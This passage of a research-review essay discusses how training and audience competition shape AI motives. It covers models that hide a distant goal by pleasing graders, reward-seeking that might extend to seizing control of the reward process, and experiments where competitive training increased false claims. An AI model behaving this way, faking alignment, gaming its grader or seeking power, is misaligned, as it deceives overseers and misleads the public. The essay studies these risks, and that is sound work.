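| A distant goal of its own | It plays along so that developers don't change it | It pursues the goal, perhaps by seeking power |

If all four earn the same score, more training of the same kind won't help developers choose among them. A promotion panel has the same difficulty with candidates who work equally hard, whether out of duty, for the salary or to take over the company.

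Højmark's method can separate a well-intentioned model from a reward-seeking one, but it cannot separate someone in the third row from someone in the fourth with certainty, and it is especially likely to miss hidden goals. A model that pleases its grader only to protect a distant goal would respond to the documents much as one that wants reward for its own sake. Some of the behaviour that the method classifies as reward-seeking could therefore be disguised power-seeking.

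The difference would matter a great deal after release. A commenter on Mallen and Shlegeris's essay argues that models that want to do well by the standards of their training probably want things that are limited in scale and time, while those that scheme for a distant goal are close to the worst case. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes other motives close to reward-seeking, such as wanting developers to deploy the model. A model with that motive might care about what happens well after its current task ends.

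Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* tentatively proposes that if flawed training is going to produce some bad motive, developers should steer the model towards a harmless form of reward-seeking as a safeguard. That might make long-term power-seeking less likely, but a very capable reward-seeker might still seek power by trying to take control of the process that hands out its reward.

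A follow-up essay, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges that the model leaves out something important, namely what happens when an AI system reflects on its motives. A system with a patchwork of habits might think them over and settle on a goal that training never rewarded.

### Training models to behave well

The same algorithm can strengthen good conduct if the grader rewards it. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI models on realistic situations from fields such as health, science and education. The training targeted traits such as truthfulness, fairness, awareness of risk and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). The models improved on dozens of tests of good behaviour, including some outside the fields used in training, and the gains persisted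 when people or prompts pushed the models to misbehave.

Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the experiment with open models, because OpenAI had not released the details of its training data. They trained for 100 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 prompts. GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, improved in unfamiliar fields and on general alignment tests, and resisted prompts that asked it to play a harmful character. Other models showed much weaker results. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their data was not good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

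These results support Boudry and Friederich's view that developers can select for obedience, since corrigibility works against power-seeking.

It is less clear how the training changed the models' motives. A reward-seeking model could learn that graders reward truthfulness and then do well on any test that looks graded. Researchers could check for this by applying Højmark's method to models trained this way. If a model still kept its promises after learning that its grader preferred finished work, its honesty would probably not depend on the grader.

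### Competing for customers, votes and attention

Customers and audiences do some of the selecting after a model is released. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, simulated this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories, and were told to stay truthful. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 people simulated by another language model each chose the one they preferred.

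El and Zou then trained each model to write more like the winning messages. In one version, which they call text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of both messages. The table shows the results for this version, tested on 1,024 new products, candidates or stories per task. A third model, GPT-4o, checked for false claims. Human labels matched its verdicts on the various kinds of harmful content in 88 of 100 cases.

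| Model and task | Wins against its untrained version | Messages with false claims before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six rows. El and Zou also found that populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour increased in both models. Real people, like the simulated customers, preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the untrained model's, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%).

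The paper's summary makes the trade-off look clearer than it is. It pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but the gain was Llama's and the rise was Qwen's. Qwen's disinformation on social media did rise by 188.6%, but that amounts to about three more false posts in every hundred. The 14% rise in misleading sales pitches is very fragile, because in two of GPT-4o's three checks of Llama's pitches, the trained and untrained versions had identical rates.

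Qwen's social media posts are the clearest case of harm. Choosing the better of two messages can at most double the share of a rare feature, so even if a false post had won every time, only about 3.3% of the winners would have contained false claims. The trained model's rate was 4.8%. It seems to have learned to be less accurate from the winners or from the audience's comments, rather than just copying the winners' rate of false claims.

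The audience also affects what competition favours. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, sex, education and income instead of by short biographies. The trained models again won more often. On average, populism and misleading sales pitches increased again, but election disinformation stayed the same and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. Real customers might also punish false claims that they can check, which simulated customers could not do.

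The experiment shows that a market can make false claims more common without any model having a goal. It isn't evidence of power-seeking, since winning brought the models no money, access or authority. It isn't clear evidence of reward-seeking either. Predicting an audience's opinions is one part of reward-seeking, but El and Zou didn't test whether the models used those predictions when they wrote.

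Developers can block some of this pressure. OpenAI's online service rejected the job when El and Zou tried to use it to train one of the company's models on election messages. They found no comparable block on training for sales or social media. Such a block also can't stop anyone from training an open model, as they did with Qwen and Llama.

### How to test which agent leads

The closest AI parallel to a human promotion would be a contest in which several agents work together and one ends up directing the rest. None of the experiments described here tested this. El and Zou's models competed for an audience's approval, and Højmark's worked alone.

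A direct test could copy the leaderless group discussions that psychologists use with students. Researchers would give four copies of a model a shared task, instruct or train one to be more dominant, and record whose plan the group adopted. They could choose the dominant copy at random, which is impossible with people, so any advantage would have to come from dominance rather than talent or family background.

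Researchers could also run far more groups with software agents. Reliably detecting an advantage as small as the one narcissists had in the human experiments would take about 430 groups, four times as many as in Brunell's first study, but software agents could complete that many quickly.

To learn about power-seeking, the researchers would then have to give the leading agent real choices. They could repeatedly offer it a larger budget or control over more agents than its task needed, make accepting hurt the task more each time, and record when it declined.
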